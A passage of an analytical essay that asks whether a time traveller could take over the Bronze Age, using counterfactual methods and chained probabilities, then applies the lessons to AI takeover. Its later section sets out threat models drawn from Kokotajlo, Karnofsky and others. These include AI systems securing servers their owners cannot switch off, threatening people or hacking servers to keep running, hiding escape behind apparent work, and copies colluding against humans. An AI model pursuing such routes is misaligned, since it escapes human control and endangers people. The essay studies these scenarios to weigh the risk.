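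Rivals copy faster when they can see how a thing works. They can see how a horse is used at a glance, while the screw in Tokitaka's gun was hidden inside the barrel. But rivals don't always copy what they can see. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay, relying on Wikipedia, says that sailors in the Indian Ocean took up the triangular lateen sail within twenty years of the Portuguese arrival, although Mediterranean ships had used it for centuries. Historians disagree about that sail's history. If the commenter is right, people in regular contact with the Mediterranean ignored a useful invention until they began losing to ships that had it.

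Korea is a clearer example, because it copied the matchlock only after a defeat. Around 1590 a Japanese lord presented some matchlocks to the Korean court, and officials put them in a storehouse. In 1592 the Japanese invaded and took Seoul in about three weeks. The Koreans then learned to make matchlocks within a year or two, with help from Japanese prisoners and deserters. A newcomer's patron should therefore avoid using a new weapon in small raids, which would alarm his neighbours into copying it before he was ready to conquer them.

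A side with better access to supplies can keep its advantage even after everyone knows the method. Gunpowder needs saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal, and Japan at first imported much of its saltpetre. Nobunaga controlled the port of Sakai from about 1569, so he could get powder and lead more easily than the Takeda, whose lands were mostly inland. Hongi could not control supplies this way, because his rivals had harbours too.

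Political unity can speed up or prevent the copying of a new weapon. A united kingdom can reform its whole army at once, but if its ruler refuses, nobody else can try. Japan's warring lords in the sixteenth century had to copy one another. Guns also suited lords with plenty of farmers to recruit because, as MLIT points out, gunners needed much less training than archers.

### What this means for a Bronze Age newcomer

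A newcomer in 1300 BC would have no competitors selling the same weapons to the enemy, but other conditions would favour copying. The neighbouring kings had bronze casters as good as the patron's, and they asked each other for craftsmen and metal. Hattusili III wrote to a fellow king, probably the king of Assyria, to explain why he had no good iron to send.

A weapon that is easy for the newcomer to build is also easy for rivals to copy. If local craftsmen can make it from a description, rival craftsmen can make it from a captured example. A weapon that needs rare materials or years of practice is harder to copy, but the newcomer will struggle to build it for the same reasons.

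The crossbow is easy to introduce. Suppose the king's workshop makes 3,000 a year, and he hides them for two years before going to war with 6,000. An enemy who captures one can press its bronze trigger into clay to make a mould. Suppose the enemy needs a year to start production and then makes crossbows at the same rate. If each army can use 10,000, the king has enough about one year and four months after the first battle, and the enemy has enough after about four years and four months.

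That gives the king about four campaigning seasons. Four victories would make his force sixteen times as large if each doubled it, about five times if each added half, and less than one and a half times if each added a tenth. A king who absorbs his neighbours efficiently could become the strongest ruler in the region, while one who only raids them would soon be no stronger than when he started. He might be worse off, because crossbows are most useful behind a wall and he would be attacking.

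Iron-making would be harder to copy, since nobody can learn to smelt by looking at a spearhead. But if the number of four-person smelting crews doubles every year, as assumed earlier, 32 people know the method by the fourth year of production. If each has a 2 per cent chance of leaving for another court that year, the chance that at least one leaves is almost half. The rival who hired that person would still have to train crews and adapt the method to his own ore, so the king might keep his lead for several more years, although plain iron spears are hardly better than bronze ones.

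Greek fire shows that an effective weapon can stay secret for much longer. From the 670s Byzantine ships sprayed their enemies with this burning liquid, and very few people knew how to make it. In 812 the Bulgars captured thirty-six of the spraying tubes and a supply of the liquid, but no record shows that they ever used them. The Byzantines seem to have eventually lost the recipe because it was so closely kept. Greek fire also did far more to defend Constantinople than to conquer anybody else, and a few trusted specialists could not have equipped a whole army.

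The newcomer might instead keep introducing new weapons as rivals copy the old ones. If crossbows give the king a four-year lead, the next weapon has to be ready by the end of it. Iron takes five or six years to develop and guns at least ten, so the newcomer would have to start work on all of them at once, with the same few craftsmen. Unless pupils could continue the work, no new weapons would follow after the newcomer's death, and rivals would catch up in the time it took them to copy the last one.

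Clean camps, which are easy to set up, may be the best way to avoid the trade-off. An enemy who saw the latrines would probably not guess that they were why fewer men were dying. A deserter could tell him, but the enemy might not believe it, just as many doctors did not believe Semmelweis.

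## What an imagined history can prove

The king who hid 6,000 crossbows for two years never existed, so nobody can check whether he would have conquered his neighbours. Any claim about what he would have done is a counterfactual, which describes what would have happened if some past fact had been different.

Historians use counterfactuals even when they write about real events. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, notes that anyone who thinks one thing caused another assumes that the effect would not have happened without the cause. Anyone who thinks Orban's great gun decided the siege of Constantinople must therefore think that Mehmed would have failed without it. But that person has to imagine only one change to a siege that several eyewitnesses described, whereas nearly everything in the time traveller's story is imaginary.

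### A clear claim with compatible assumptions

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for judging historical counterfactuals. The philosopher Veli Virmajoki raised problems with these tests in *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (2020).

The test of clarity requires an imagined history to state a specific change and a specific result. "A modern person could have taken over the Bronze Age" states neither. A clear version would be "If a metalworker with two years' preparation had reached the Hittite capital in 1300 BC without any equipment, the Hittites would have ruled Egypt within twenty years."

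*Cultural accumulation* reports a looser claim that Katja Grace had heard, that some humans would "have a shot" at taking over the world. Someone defending this claim can choose the best candidate alive, so showing that a marketing professor would do badly doesn't refute it. "A shot" could also mean a 2 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance, so two people who agreed on the probability might still disagree about whether the claim is true.

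Lebow also wants anyone who imagines a different history to state the conditions the change depends on. Some historians have argued that prompt public health measures could have saved many lives during the Black Death. Lebow replies that towns would have had to believe that people could stop a plague, and would have needed the power to restrict trade against the merchants' wishes. He thinks both were unrealistic at the time, although Dubrovnik began isolating travellers in 1377, only about thirty years later. The newcomer's clean camps depend on a similar belief, but a Bronze Age commander would probably blame an epidemic on an angry god.

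The assumptions must also be compatible with one another. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that the American economy would have grown almost as fast in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because Americans would have developed the car engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that people who could build cars would also have built railways.

Takeover stories can be inconsistent about how easily people adopt a new weapon. The patron's bronze casters can make a crossbow trigger from a description, while the casters in the next kingdom cannot copy one they have in their hands. Failure stories can be inconsistent in the opposite way, with a court too conservative to try a new weapon and rivals who copy it immediately. A teller can repair either story by giving a reason for the difference, such as a king who controls the only supply of some material.

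An imagined history can be informative even if it starts from an impossible event. Virmajoki gives the example of bacteria that double every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. We can tell that if there had been 8,000 instead of 4,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later, even though the bacteria could not have reached 8,000 by then. Likewise, nobody has to explain how the newcomer reached 1300 BC. But the newcomer must not benefit from the impossible arrival. If the king obeys the newcomer because he saw them appear in a flash of light, the story is no longer about what modern knowledge can do.

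### More than one changed fact

Tetlock and Belkin also thought a counterfactual should alter as few well-established facts as possible. Lebow's example is the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. His procession took a wrong turn and his car stopped in front of the assassin. He would probably have lived if the procession had kept to the planned route.

A time traveller is closer to Napoleon with missiles, Virmajoki's example of what this rule excludes. Lebow calls such cases miracle counterfactuals. He does not hold them to real-world tests, and values them because they make researchers think about questions they would otherwise avoid. Virmajoki agrees that a far-fetched change can be worth studying, but warns that it may be too hard to evaluate because there are no real cases to compare it with.

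A time traveller also introduces several changes at once. The traveller brings knowledge of metals, a habit of experimenting, germs, resistance to other germs, and perhaps a memory of what is going to happen. The writer decides how long the traveller prepared, which king takes an interest and which experiments work, as Twain and Anderson did in their fiction. If the traveller succeeds with all these advantages, we cannot tell which of them mattered.

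The changes also affect one another. Lebow considers the idea that if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But Nixon would probably also have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and if they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no missiles to bomb. Similarly, if the Hittites had thousands of crossbows by 1290 BC, the Egyptians might never march north to fight at Kadesh in 1274, and a newcomer's memory of how that battle went would be useless.

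Later events can also undo a change. Lebow reports that the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think the Spanish Armada could have landed an army in 1588 and conquered England. But they expect England would have broken free fairly soon, because the next Spanish king was much less capable. In the newcomer's case, many of the palace kingdoms collapsed around 1200 BC, and the Hittites abandoned their capital. An empire founded in 1290 BC would have had to survive that crisis, whose causes historians still dispute, to count as a lasting takeover.

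Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, recommends small changes and fairly short-term predictions. He also asks whether rivals' reactions would return history to its original course. By this standard, the newcomer's first working crossbow is a reasonable subject, unlike an empire twenty years later, because building it would take only months and involve few people.

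A safer approach is to imagine a small change to a real newcomer's life. Suppose the Byzantine emperor had found the money to keep Orban in 1452. Mehmed would still have had his other gun-founders. The defenders could hardly have used a gun as large as the one Orban built for Mehmed, since firing even their smaller cannon shook their own walls. Orban's change of employer therefore probably made only a modest difference. Historians can check each part of this argument, although they cannot infer from it what a person with three thousand years of later knowledge would do.

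### Theory, statistics and predictions

Tetlock and Belkin say the links in the story should also fit established theories and statistics, but Lebow says that international relations has no generally accepted theories. One school expects weaker states to unite against a rising power, and so stop the newcomer's patron after a victory or two. Kokotajlo expects them to join whoever looks likely to win. Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed that each school might "foster its own favorite set of supporting counterfactuals", which Levy calls "counterfactuals of convenience".

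Research has not settled which school is right. Lebow's review describes computer simulations by the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman in which one state regularly came to dominate the others, especially when defence was stronger than attack. If real states behave the same way, this is encouraging for a newcomer whose best weapon is the crossbow. The review also describes a less encouraging principle from Mark Elvin's history of China, that an empire expands until the burdens of its size cancel out its technological lead. If Elvin is right, the patron's empire would stop growing at that point and would be in trouble once its rivals also had crossbows.

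Any estimate of the inventor's chances depends on which historical cases the storyteller counts. The inventor could be grouped with castaways, most of whom died young or worked for somebody else, or with founders of dynasties, who all succeeded by definition.

Finally, a good counterfactual should have testable implications. The bicycle bet in the comments on *Cultural accumulation* was an attempt at such a test. A more relevant test would give a prepared volunteer some bronze-casting tools, a few craftsmen who spoke another language, and three months to make a crossbow.

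Even a clear result might not end the argument because, as Virmajoki points out, a prediction can fail through a fault in a background assumption. For example, a sceptic can blame the failure of Thomas Thwaites's first attempt to smelt iron on his tools, while a believer can blame it on his lack of practice. Workshop trials also cannot show political outcomes, such as whether a defeated king would stay loyal.

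### What vivid stories do to experts

People tend to find an outcome more likely once they have pictured it. In a 1977 experiment that Lebow describes, people who read imagined life histories of former therapy patients judged the outcomes described to be more likely than non-readers did. The effect remained even when everyone knew the histories were hypothetical.

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked experts on world politics how inevitable the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis had been. One group answered without help. Another first read about three moments when the crisis might have gone differently, and a third read about the same moments with arguments for why each alternative was plausible. The experts who had read about the alternatives thought the outcome less inevitable than those who had not.

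The experts' probabilities were also inconsistent. Tetlock and Lebow asked when some kind of peaceful ending became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible. The answers should match, because an expert who gave peace a 70 per cent chance on a certain day should have given all the violent endings together 30 per cent. But the experts gave the violent endings a higher chance than their estimates for peace implied. The mismatch grew when they judged kinds of violence separately, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean and fighting that spread. Their probabilities then added up to well over 100 per cent. Tetlock described a similar result in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, when he asked experts whether the West was bound to dominate the world.

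Thinking about separate cases can also improve a judgement. In a 1994 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, students estimated that 58 per cent of American deaths had natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73 per cent, which was closer to the true figure of about 92 per cent. Similarly, imagining alternatives can remind people who know how a war ended that it might have ended differently. But the experts' totals of more than 100 per cent show that considering cases separately can also push estimates too high.

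A vivid story of takeover or failure can make that outcome seem more likely than it is. A takeover will seem more believable to someone who has just followed a newcomer from the palace workshop to the conquest of Babylon, and less believable to someone who has just read about fevers, jealous courtiers and burst gun barrels. A sceptic might think of twelve ways for the newcomer to die and give each a reasonable-sounding 15 per cent, without noticing that these add up to 180 per cent. The newcomer can die in only one of these ways, so the total cannot exceed 100 per cent.

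A partial remedy is to list every kind of ending and make the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Suppose somebody gives the time-traveller a 35 per cent chance of an early death, 40 of life as a labourer, 25 of private wealth, 30 of serving a king without much effect, 20 of changing the outcome of a war and 10 of founding a lasting empire. The total is 160, so each figure has to shrink by more than a third, and the empire's chance falls to about 6 per cent. The probabilities are then consistent, but the ending the person pictured most clearly still gets too large a share.

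Experts with firm theories may have the opposite problem. Tetlock and Lebow found that the experts most committed to a general law and most fond of definite explanations were more likely to deny that history had nearly gone another way. Someone convinced that technology can only advance one layer of tools at a time might reject a newcomer's shortcut without examining how it works.

### Seven steps to an empire

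Extra detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off relations in the following year. The average answer was 0.14 per cent. Other forecasters estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete break in relations, and their average was 0.47 per cent. The chance of both events cannot be higher than the chance of a break in relations alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which relations break off.

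To take over, the newcomer has to survive the first year, learn the language, win a patron, make a better weapon, equip an army with it, beat the main rivals before they copy it, and keep control of the conquered land. If each of these seven steps has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 0.7⁷, or about 8 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 48 per cent.

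So modest disagreements about each step produce a large disagreement about the overall chance. But even the lower figure does not refute the claim that Grace heard, because someone with an 8 per cent chance of taking over the world arguably has a shot at it.

The teller also chooses the number of steps. If a sceptic splits each step in two and still gives every half a 70 per cent chance, the result drops to 0.7 per cent, although nothing about the newcomer has changed. To keep the result the same, each half needs a chance of about 84 per cent. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. One result cannot prove that estimate wrong, but Silver later wrote that it was an educated guess and did not come from a statistical model.

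Multiplying the chances works only if each figure is the chance of completing a step after all the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose half of all prepared travellers are capable, with a 90 per cent chance at every step, and the other half have a 50 per cent chance. The average chance at each step is still 70 per cent, but the chance of completing all seven is 24 per cent, instead of the 8 per cent found by multiplying the averages. A traveller who has completed three steps is probably one of the capable ones, so the chance of completing the fourth is 84 per cent.

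Success can also make the next step harder. A patron who wins several wars alarms the remaining kings, and a newcomer who becomes powerful alarms the patron. If each of the first six steps still has a 70 per cent chance but the chance of keeping control falls to 20 per cent, the overall chance of success is only about 2 per cent.

A newcomer who cannot make a crossbow might also try something else, and one whom the Hittites turn away might go to Assyria. If every step except survival has a fallback that works half the time, the chance of completing each of those six steps rises from 70 to 85 per cent, and the chance of completing all seven rises to 26 per cent. In practice, the fallbacks would take time, which would limit how many the newcomer could try in one lifetime.

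In Lebow's more extreme example of a long chain, Mozart lives to sixty-five, changes European art and politics, and so prevents both world wars and the Holocaust. If each step has even odds, the whole chain has about a 3 per cent chance of happening with five steps and well under 1 per cent with eight. But he warns that these low figures do not mean that the real course of history was inevitable, since any one detailed alternative is very improbable. Researchers should therefore specify whether they mean one particular world, a group of similar worlds, or any world unlike ours. A Hittite conquest of Egypt with crossbows is one particular world, while the claim that the newcomer would have changed the balance of power somehow covers many worlds, and could be likely even if each of them is not.

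### What the thought experiment is good for

A detailed imagined history can help to show that a newcomer could succeed, if every step is known to be possible and the steps are compatible. That answers the objection that no newcomer could ever succeed, which few people make. Grace made the weaker objection that success is implausible. Real conquests are better evidence than invented ones, even though people usually pick the successful ones. A story of failure cannot prove that success is impossible, because one traveller's death does not show that every traveller would die.

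The thought experiment is much worse at showing how likely a takeover is. We can still compare the chances of different outcomes, even for such a strange event. *Allegedly Unique Events* (2019), a Marginal Revolution post, makes such a comparison to answer the objection that nuclear war has no probability. It argues that nuclear war was surely more likely during the Cuban missile crisis than soon afterwards, when the two sides had a hotline and a test ban treaty. Similarly, a newcomer who speaks the language has a better chance than one who doesn't, and tipping one war is more likely than founding an empire. But the calculations above give results from 2 to 48 per cent, and nobody has measured the probabilities used in them.

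An imagined history is most useful for finding out why people disagree. Lebow reports that historians who argued over whether the Soviet Union would have developed differently without Stalin never settled the question. But to argue about it, they had to state their assumptions about the Communist Party, which they could then look for evidence about. The table similarly shows the assumptions of two imaginary people, a believer and a sceptic. The figures are made up and are not estimates by Kokotajlo or Grace.

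| Step | Believer | Sceptic | Believer's figure divided by sceptic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive the first year | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Learn the language | 95% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Win a patron | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Make a better weapon | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Equip an army | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Win before rivals copy it | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Keep control | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| All seven | 18% | 0.4% | 46 |

The sceptic and the believer differ most about the weapon and about keeping control. Their disagreements about disease and language hardly affect the result. If a workshop trial persuaded the sceptic to accept the believer's figure for the weapon, the sceptic's total would rise only to about 1.2 per cent. Accepting the believer's figure for keeping control as well would raise it to 3.5 per cent. Historians could study how likely an inventor would be to keep control by measuring how long real upstarts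 and their heirs stayed in power.

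## What carries over to artificial intelligence

Kokotajlo collected his examples of conquest to answer a claim about AI, which he attributed to Katja Grace and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. As he summarised it, one actor can take over the world only if it has more power than everybody else combined. It must therefore start out very strong, as the United States or China would, or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while. The people he was answering thought such faster growth unlikely because they expected AI systems to improve in many places at once.

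### Whether one actor must outweigh all the others

Grace and Christiano make narrower claims in their own essays. Both doubt that one AI system would get far ahead, but neither argument relies on the rule that a conqueror must have over half the world's power. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that the world will have very powerful AI before it has incredibly powerful AI, so whoever builds the best system will face rivals who already have good ones. He still saw a danger, and in *What failure looks like* (2019) he described many AI systems gradually gaining influence until humans could no longer correct them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace argued that humans owe their power more to shared knowledge and cooperation than to individual intelligence. If so, a system that can outthink one person is not necessarily a match for a society.

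That rule holds only if everybody else fights together. Suppose nineteen powers are equally strong and a twentieth, which has better AI, is twice as strong as any of them, giving it less than a tenth of the total strength. At m = 5 in the contest formula, its chance of beating all nineteen at once is about one in 77,000. If it fights them one at a time and absorbs each loser, its chance of beating them all rises to about 96 per cent. Kokotajlo is therefore right that the rule is false in general, though it would be a good guide if the others saw the danger early and united.

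He also considered the more specific objection that if an AI system took over North Korea and used it as a base for conquest, the United States and China would crush it together. According to this objection, its army would for some years still look much like other armies, but with better drones, rockets and sensors. Kokotajlo replied that people underestimate such improvements, just as they would have underestimated the Spaniards' equipment in Mexico.

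North Korea is less hopelessly outnumbered than it first appears. It has about 1.3 million active troops, while the United States and China together have roughly 3.3 million. Under Lanchester's square law, each North Korean soldier would need to be about six and a half times as effective as an enemy soldier, which better equipment might conceivably achieve. But the American and Chinese economies together are more than a thousand times as large as North Korea's, so in a long war they could replace their losses far faster. All three countries also have nuclear weapons, which the law does not cover. The comparison with Mexico is weak too, if Devereaux is right that the Spanish were thousands of years ahead. The AI system would do better to keep the United States and China from joining forces, which might not be very hard.

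In his talk, Kokotajlo said a realistic AI takeover would mostly not be military. When pressed to name a weapon that could still matter, he suggested a rifle with a camera that fires only when the barrel is pointing at the target, so that a soldier could hold it round a corner and wave it about. Somebody pointed out that versions of this already existed. The rifle is therefore a good example of an improvement that needs no new science but is also available to everyone.

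His essay describes a different route to power. One group of people takes advice from AI systems and defeats another group, and the advisers "somehow" end up as the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down those who don't. The word "somehow" leaves the difficult step unexplained. Most foreign experts who helped a king win wars remained his servants, but James Brooke became a ruler, partly because he owned an armed ship that his patron could not take away. For an AI system, the equivalent would be running on computers that its owners could not switch off.

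Kokotajlo suggested that an AI system might gain some independence with a tactic like that of Cortés, who won a hearing by claiming to speak for a distant king who would send more men. The system could say that any later system people built would give the same advice, so they must either accept the advice or give up using AI. Kokotajlo noted that this might be true, since systems built in similar ways could well agree. People could test the claim by asking a differently built system, as long as they had one they trusted.

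### Knowing answers and finding them

A time traveller carries answers that other people have already tested. An AI system that has learned from human writing knows much of what humans know, but must discover anything beyond that for itself. *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007), a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, separates these two advantages.

Yudkowsky imagines a telephone to Archimedes, the Greek mathematician, that transmits the method a speaker used to arrive at a statement. Archimedes hears what he would have said by following the same method. A caller who says that women should have the vote is probably just repeating what modern culture recommends, so Archimedes hears what his own culture recommended, which is to install a virtuous tyrant. Similarly, if the caller says that the Earth circles the Sun, Archimedes hears that the Sun circles the Earth.

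A caller who starts from a conclusion and looks for clever arguments to support it sends Archimedes clever arguments for what Greeks already believed. But if the caller has seriously questioned the scientific method and talks about those doubts, Archimedes hears doubts about trusting authority. When readers proposed teaching him decimal notation or calculus, Yudkowsky answered that Archimedes would hear about Roman numerals, or perhaps Pythagoras's work on musical harmony. Yudkowsky thought that Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, might have something useful to say.

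One reader objected that no rule could decide which ancient belief corresponds to which modern one. That is a fair criticism of the telephone, but the distinction still holds. Another reader remarked that without the advantage of information, we have only the quality of our brains and the amount and quality of the thinking we have done with them.

The newcomer with the crossbow could offer almost no help over this telephone. He did not invent the trigger, so he could only describe a bow that the king's craftsmen already had. An AI system developing a new weapon is like a caller who has to say something original. Kokotajlo estimates that knowing something is possible takes a person 90 per cent of the way there, but this does not help the AI system, which has no time traveller to tell it which weapons are possible.

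An AI system may still have some of the traveller's advantage. One that has read millions of papers might find that chemists solved a problem decades ago that engineers are still working on. People may also have overlooked other useful ideas, as weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years although it needed no new tools. Nobody knows how many such ideas there are, or whether any of them would affect who holds power.

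### Three hundred million workers

Unlike a time traveller, an AI system starts inside a modern economy with electricity, factories and the internet, so a lack of tools is a much smaller obstacle. It can also make copies of itself. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) estimates how many copies there might be if the systems were only about as capable as people.

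Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first one, around 2036, would take 10³⁰ calculations, and that running a copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training would therefore be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. If the copies never rested, they would work over four times as many hours as the same number of people.

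Karnofsky took the figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who studies how AI is likely to develop, but his running cost is a tenth of the report's central estimate. The table shows how much the answer depends on both assumptions.

| Calculations a second to run one copy | Copies for a year, if training takes 10³⁰ | Copies for a year, if training takes 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | About 320 million | About 3.2 million |
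| 10¹⁵ | About 32 million | About 320,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | About 3.2 million | About 32,000 |

Even the smallest number is far more than Cortés had. Karnofsky also expected the copies to earn money and rent more computers, so their number would grow after the first year. But the number of workers is a poor measure of what they could do. In *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a self-described non-specialist on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who appeared within about a year, or that most industries could use them. The writer thought a takeover was plausible even without such large numbers.

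Adding copies also speeds up thinking much more than it speeds up experiments. If 300 million copies could divide up a thousand working years of thought perfectly, they would finish in under two minutes. But a hundred three-day smelts, each planned from the result of the one before, would still take 300 days. Building more furnaces helps only when the trials don't depend on one another. A large population of AI systems would therefore progress fastest in mathematics and software, where a test can take seconds, and much more slowly in developing new materials or medicines.

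Humans could turn the computers off, so Karnofsky thought the copies would need a headquarters, property where they could run safely. They might persuade or threaten people into renting it for them, or break into a company's servers and make it look as though they were still doing the company's work. He thought a single escaped system might be even more dangerous if people had deliberately kept the number of AI systems low, because there would be plenty of spare computers and little competition for them.

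Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so none of them could overpower the rest. Karnofsky accepted this as an answer to many stories about new weapons, but not where the AI systems had different aims from humans and were willing to cooperate with each other, because the contest would then be between all the AI systems and all the people.

Many AI systems would be more like a large immigrant population than a lone newcomer, and whether they could take over depends on whether they see themselves as one side. Karnofsky set aside the question of why they would, and promised to discuss it later. If they don't, people facing an ambitious AI system will have AI systems of their own, and the advantages will partly cancel out, as they did in Hawaii when both sides had cannon and foreign gunners.

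### Practical skill, persuasion and copying

Research on real AI systems bears on several of these points, although none of it tests takeover directly.

A newcomer's hardest problem was often tacit knowledge, and an AI system has to pass on practical skill through words and pictures. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether chatbots could do this. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks based on how researchers build a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models as well as the internet completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet.

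In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, although chance could explain the gap. So few people completed everything that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The participants also used models from the middle of 2025, and later ones may give better instruction. More importantly for takeover, an AI system could try to hire people who already knew how to run a laboratory instead of training novices, just as Martín López built his ships with carpenters who already knew how to work wood.

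Hiring or recruiting people requires persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results favour the believers, because persuasion is the ability that Kokotajlo's diplomatic account of conquest needs most.

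But giving money to a charity is a small decision, and no enemy is trying to talk the donor out of it. A general considering defecting risks his life and hears from both sides, each of which may have an AI system to write its messages. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés because they already wanted to destroy Tenochtitlan. An AI system with no such quarrel to exploit would have a harder job, however well it argued. But it could talk to millions of people at once and would need to persuade only some of them.

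The advantage would also disappear if rivals soon had equally good systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone could download were about three months behind the best models overall. A year earlier, using different measures, it had estimated the gap at about a year. Both gaps are much shorter than Hongi Hika's ten-year lead in muskets.

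Whether a three-month lead is enough depends on how fast the leader is growing. If its strength doubles every year, the lead makes it about 19 per cent stronger than a rival on the same path, roughly the advantage that the newcomer gave one of two equal kings in the earlier example. If its strength doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as strong. A short copying time is therefore reassuring only if growth is not too fast.

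Epoch's estimate compares scores on tests of ability, so it does not measure how long a rival would need to match a leader's army or influence over its allies. It also excludes systems that companies keep secret. A thief could copy a model much faster than a rival could build a comparable one, since a model is a large file, but would still need the computers to run it. Similarly, a Japanese lord who owned muskets still had to obtain gunpowder.

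### Growth across the whole economy

People who expect AI systems to pull ahead think so because the systems could improve themselves. More efficient software lets the same computers run more copies of a system, and those copies then do more software research. Economists ask how quickly that research gets harder.

Suppose that each time the total amount of research doubles, the software becomes efficient enough to run 2ʳ times as many copies. If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, so growth is fast but steady. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, and progress speeds up until something else limits it. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer, so progress slows down even though the number of copies keeps rising.

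The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), discussed this with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked at Epoch and just founded a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu said the evidence on real software could not settle which side of the line AI research falls on. He also thought the model left out researchers' need for computers to run experiments, not only ideas.

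Kokotajlo asked some AI researchers how much their work would slow down with a thirtieth of the computing power, and they said they would make about a third as much progress. AI researchers who thought thirty times as fast would have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work. On this estimate, they would make a third as much progress per hour but do thirty times as many hours of work, so research would go about ten times as fast.

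Erdil did not trust the estimate, because a researcher who imagines losing most of their computers can still read about experiments run by better-equipped people. Nobody has seen what happens when the whole field has thirty times less computing power per hour of thought. This is a good objection, and it also applies to the sceptics' estimates, which rest on years when computers and researchers increased together.

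Erdil and Besiroglu still expected explosive growth, but across the whole economy. Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did farming, transport, finance, law and the growth of cities, and none of them could have changed so much alone. Erdil used standard economic figures in which output rises by about 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent more labour, and about 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent more capital, such as machines and buildings. On those figures, ten times as many workers with the same capital produce about four times as much, while ten times as many workers with ten times the capital produce about eight times as much.

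They would therefore expect AI workers to need many more factories and supply chains before they could transform the world, which would give the existing owners time to respond. They also calculated that if a $30,000 computer chip could do the work of a person who earns $50,000 to $100,000 a year, it would pay for itself within months, and the AI economy might double about once a year. This calculation assumes software as good as a human mind. In 2025 Erdil did not expect AI to do every job that people can do remotely until about 2045, but the argument about factories does not depend on that date.

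Erdil also gave the example of an army with excellent leaders but only a hundred soldiers, which will not get very far. Kokotajlo has a strong answer, because Cortés started with about five hundred men and recruited the rest of his army in Mexico. An AI system might likewise acquire the workers and factories it lacked without waiting for the economy to produce them.

Patel asked what it would take to build an iPhone in the year 1000, and supposed that somebody would have to recreate nearly every technology in between. Kokotajlo replied, as Patel reported it, that an AI system does not need to build anything so exotic, and that what matters is when AI systems and their robots come to have more physical power than humans. Erdil asked why anyone should imagine a separate AI economy, since AI systems would work more efficiently by buying from existing suppliers. Patel answered that the East India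 Company had also relied on local workers and markets, and it took over anyway.

By this stage Erdil and Patel disagreed more about motives than about power. Erdil accepted that AI systems would eventually do most of the work in the economy, and that they could then probably take over if they all decided to. But he doubted that "all AI systems" was a natural group, and asked why young people don't unite against everyone else. Patel replied that many AI systems would be copies of one another, which should make cooperation easier. He also cited Kokotajlo's point that conquerors don't have to be united, since Cortés won despite having to fight other Spaniards.

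Erdil compared AI systems' position to that of the United States, which could easily invade Guatemala but has little reason to. If AI systems already received most of the world's income under existing laws, they would gain little by breaking those laws to take the rest. Besiroglu added that war wastes resources, so both sides would normally do better to negotiate. He thought wars usually had some further cause, such as a mistaken view of which side was stronger.

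That is a reason to expect less fighting, but it does not rule out takeover, because the weaker side may negotiate away nearly everything. Patel gave the example of China's settlements with Britain after the Opium Wars, which may have been better for China than more fighting, though China would have preferred never to face the choice. A peaceful handover might suit many people if it made them much richer, as Besiroglu thought it could. They would still depend on the AI systems' continued goodwill, much as a kingdom that let a newcomer's side take charge of its army would depend on the newcomer.

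### Whether historical precedents are good evidence

The economist James Miller disagrees with people who think all these comparisons are pointless because nothing like a superhuman AI system has ever existed. His essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), written with a lot of help from AI, lists thirteen ways such a system might cause a catastrophe and matches each to cases where something similar has already happened. He argues that the fears are therefore extensions of familiar patterns.

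Several of Miller's cases resemble modern AI more than the conquistadors do, because people let the stronger party in. In 1644 a Ming general opened a pass in the Great Wall to the Manchus, who helped him defeat a rebel army and then took over China. Miller thinks governments might similarly give an AI system control in an emergency and then be unable to take it back.

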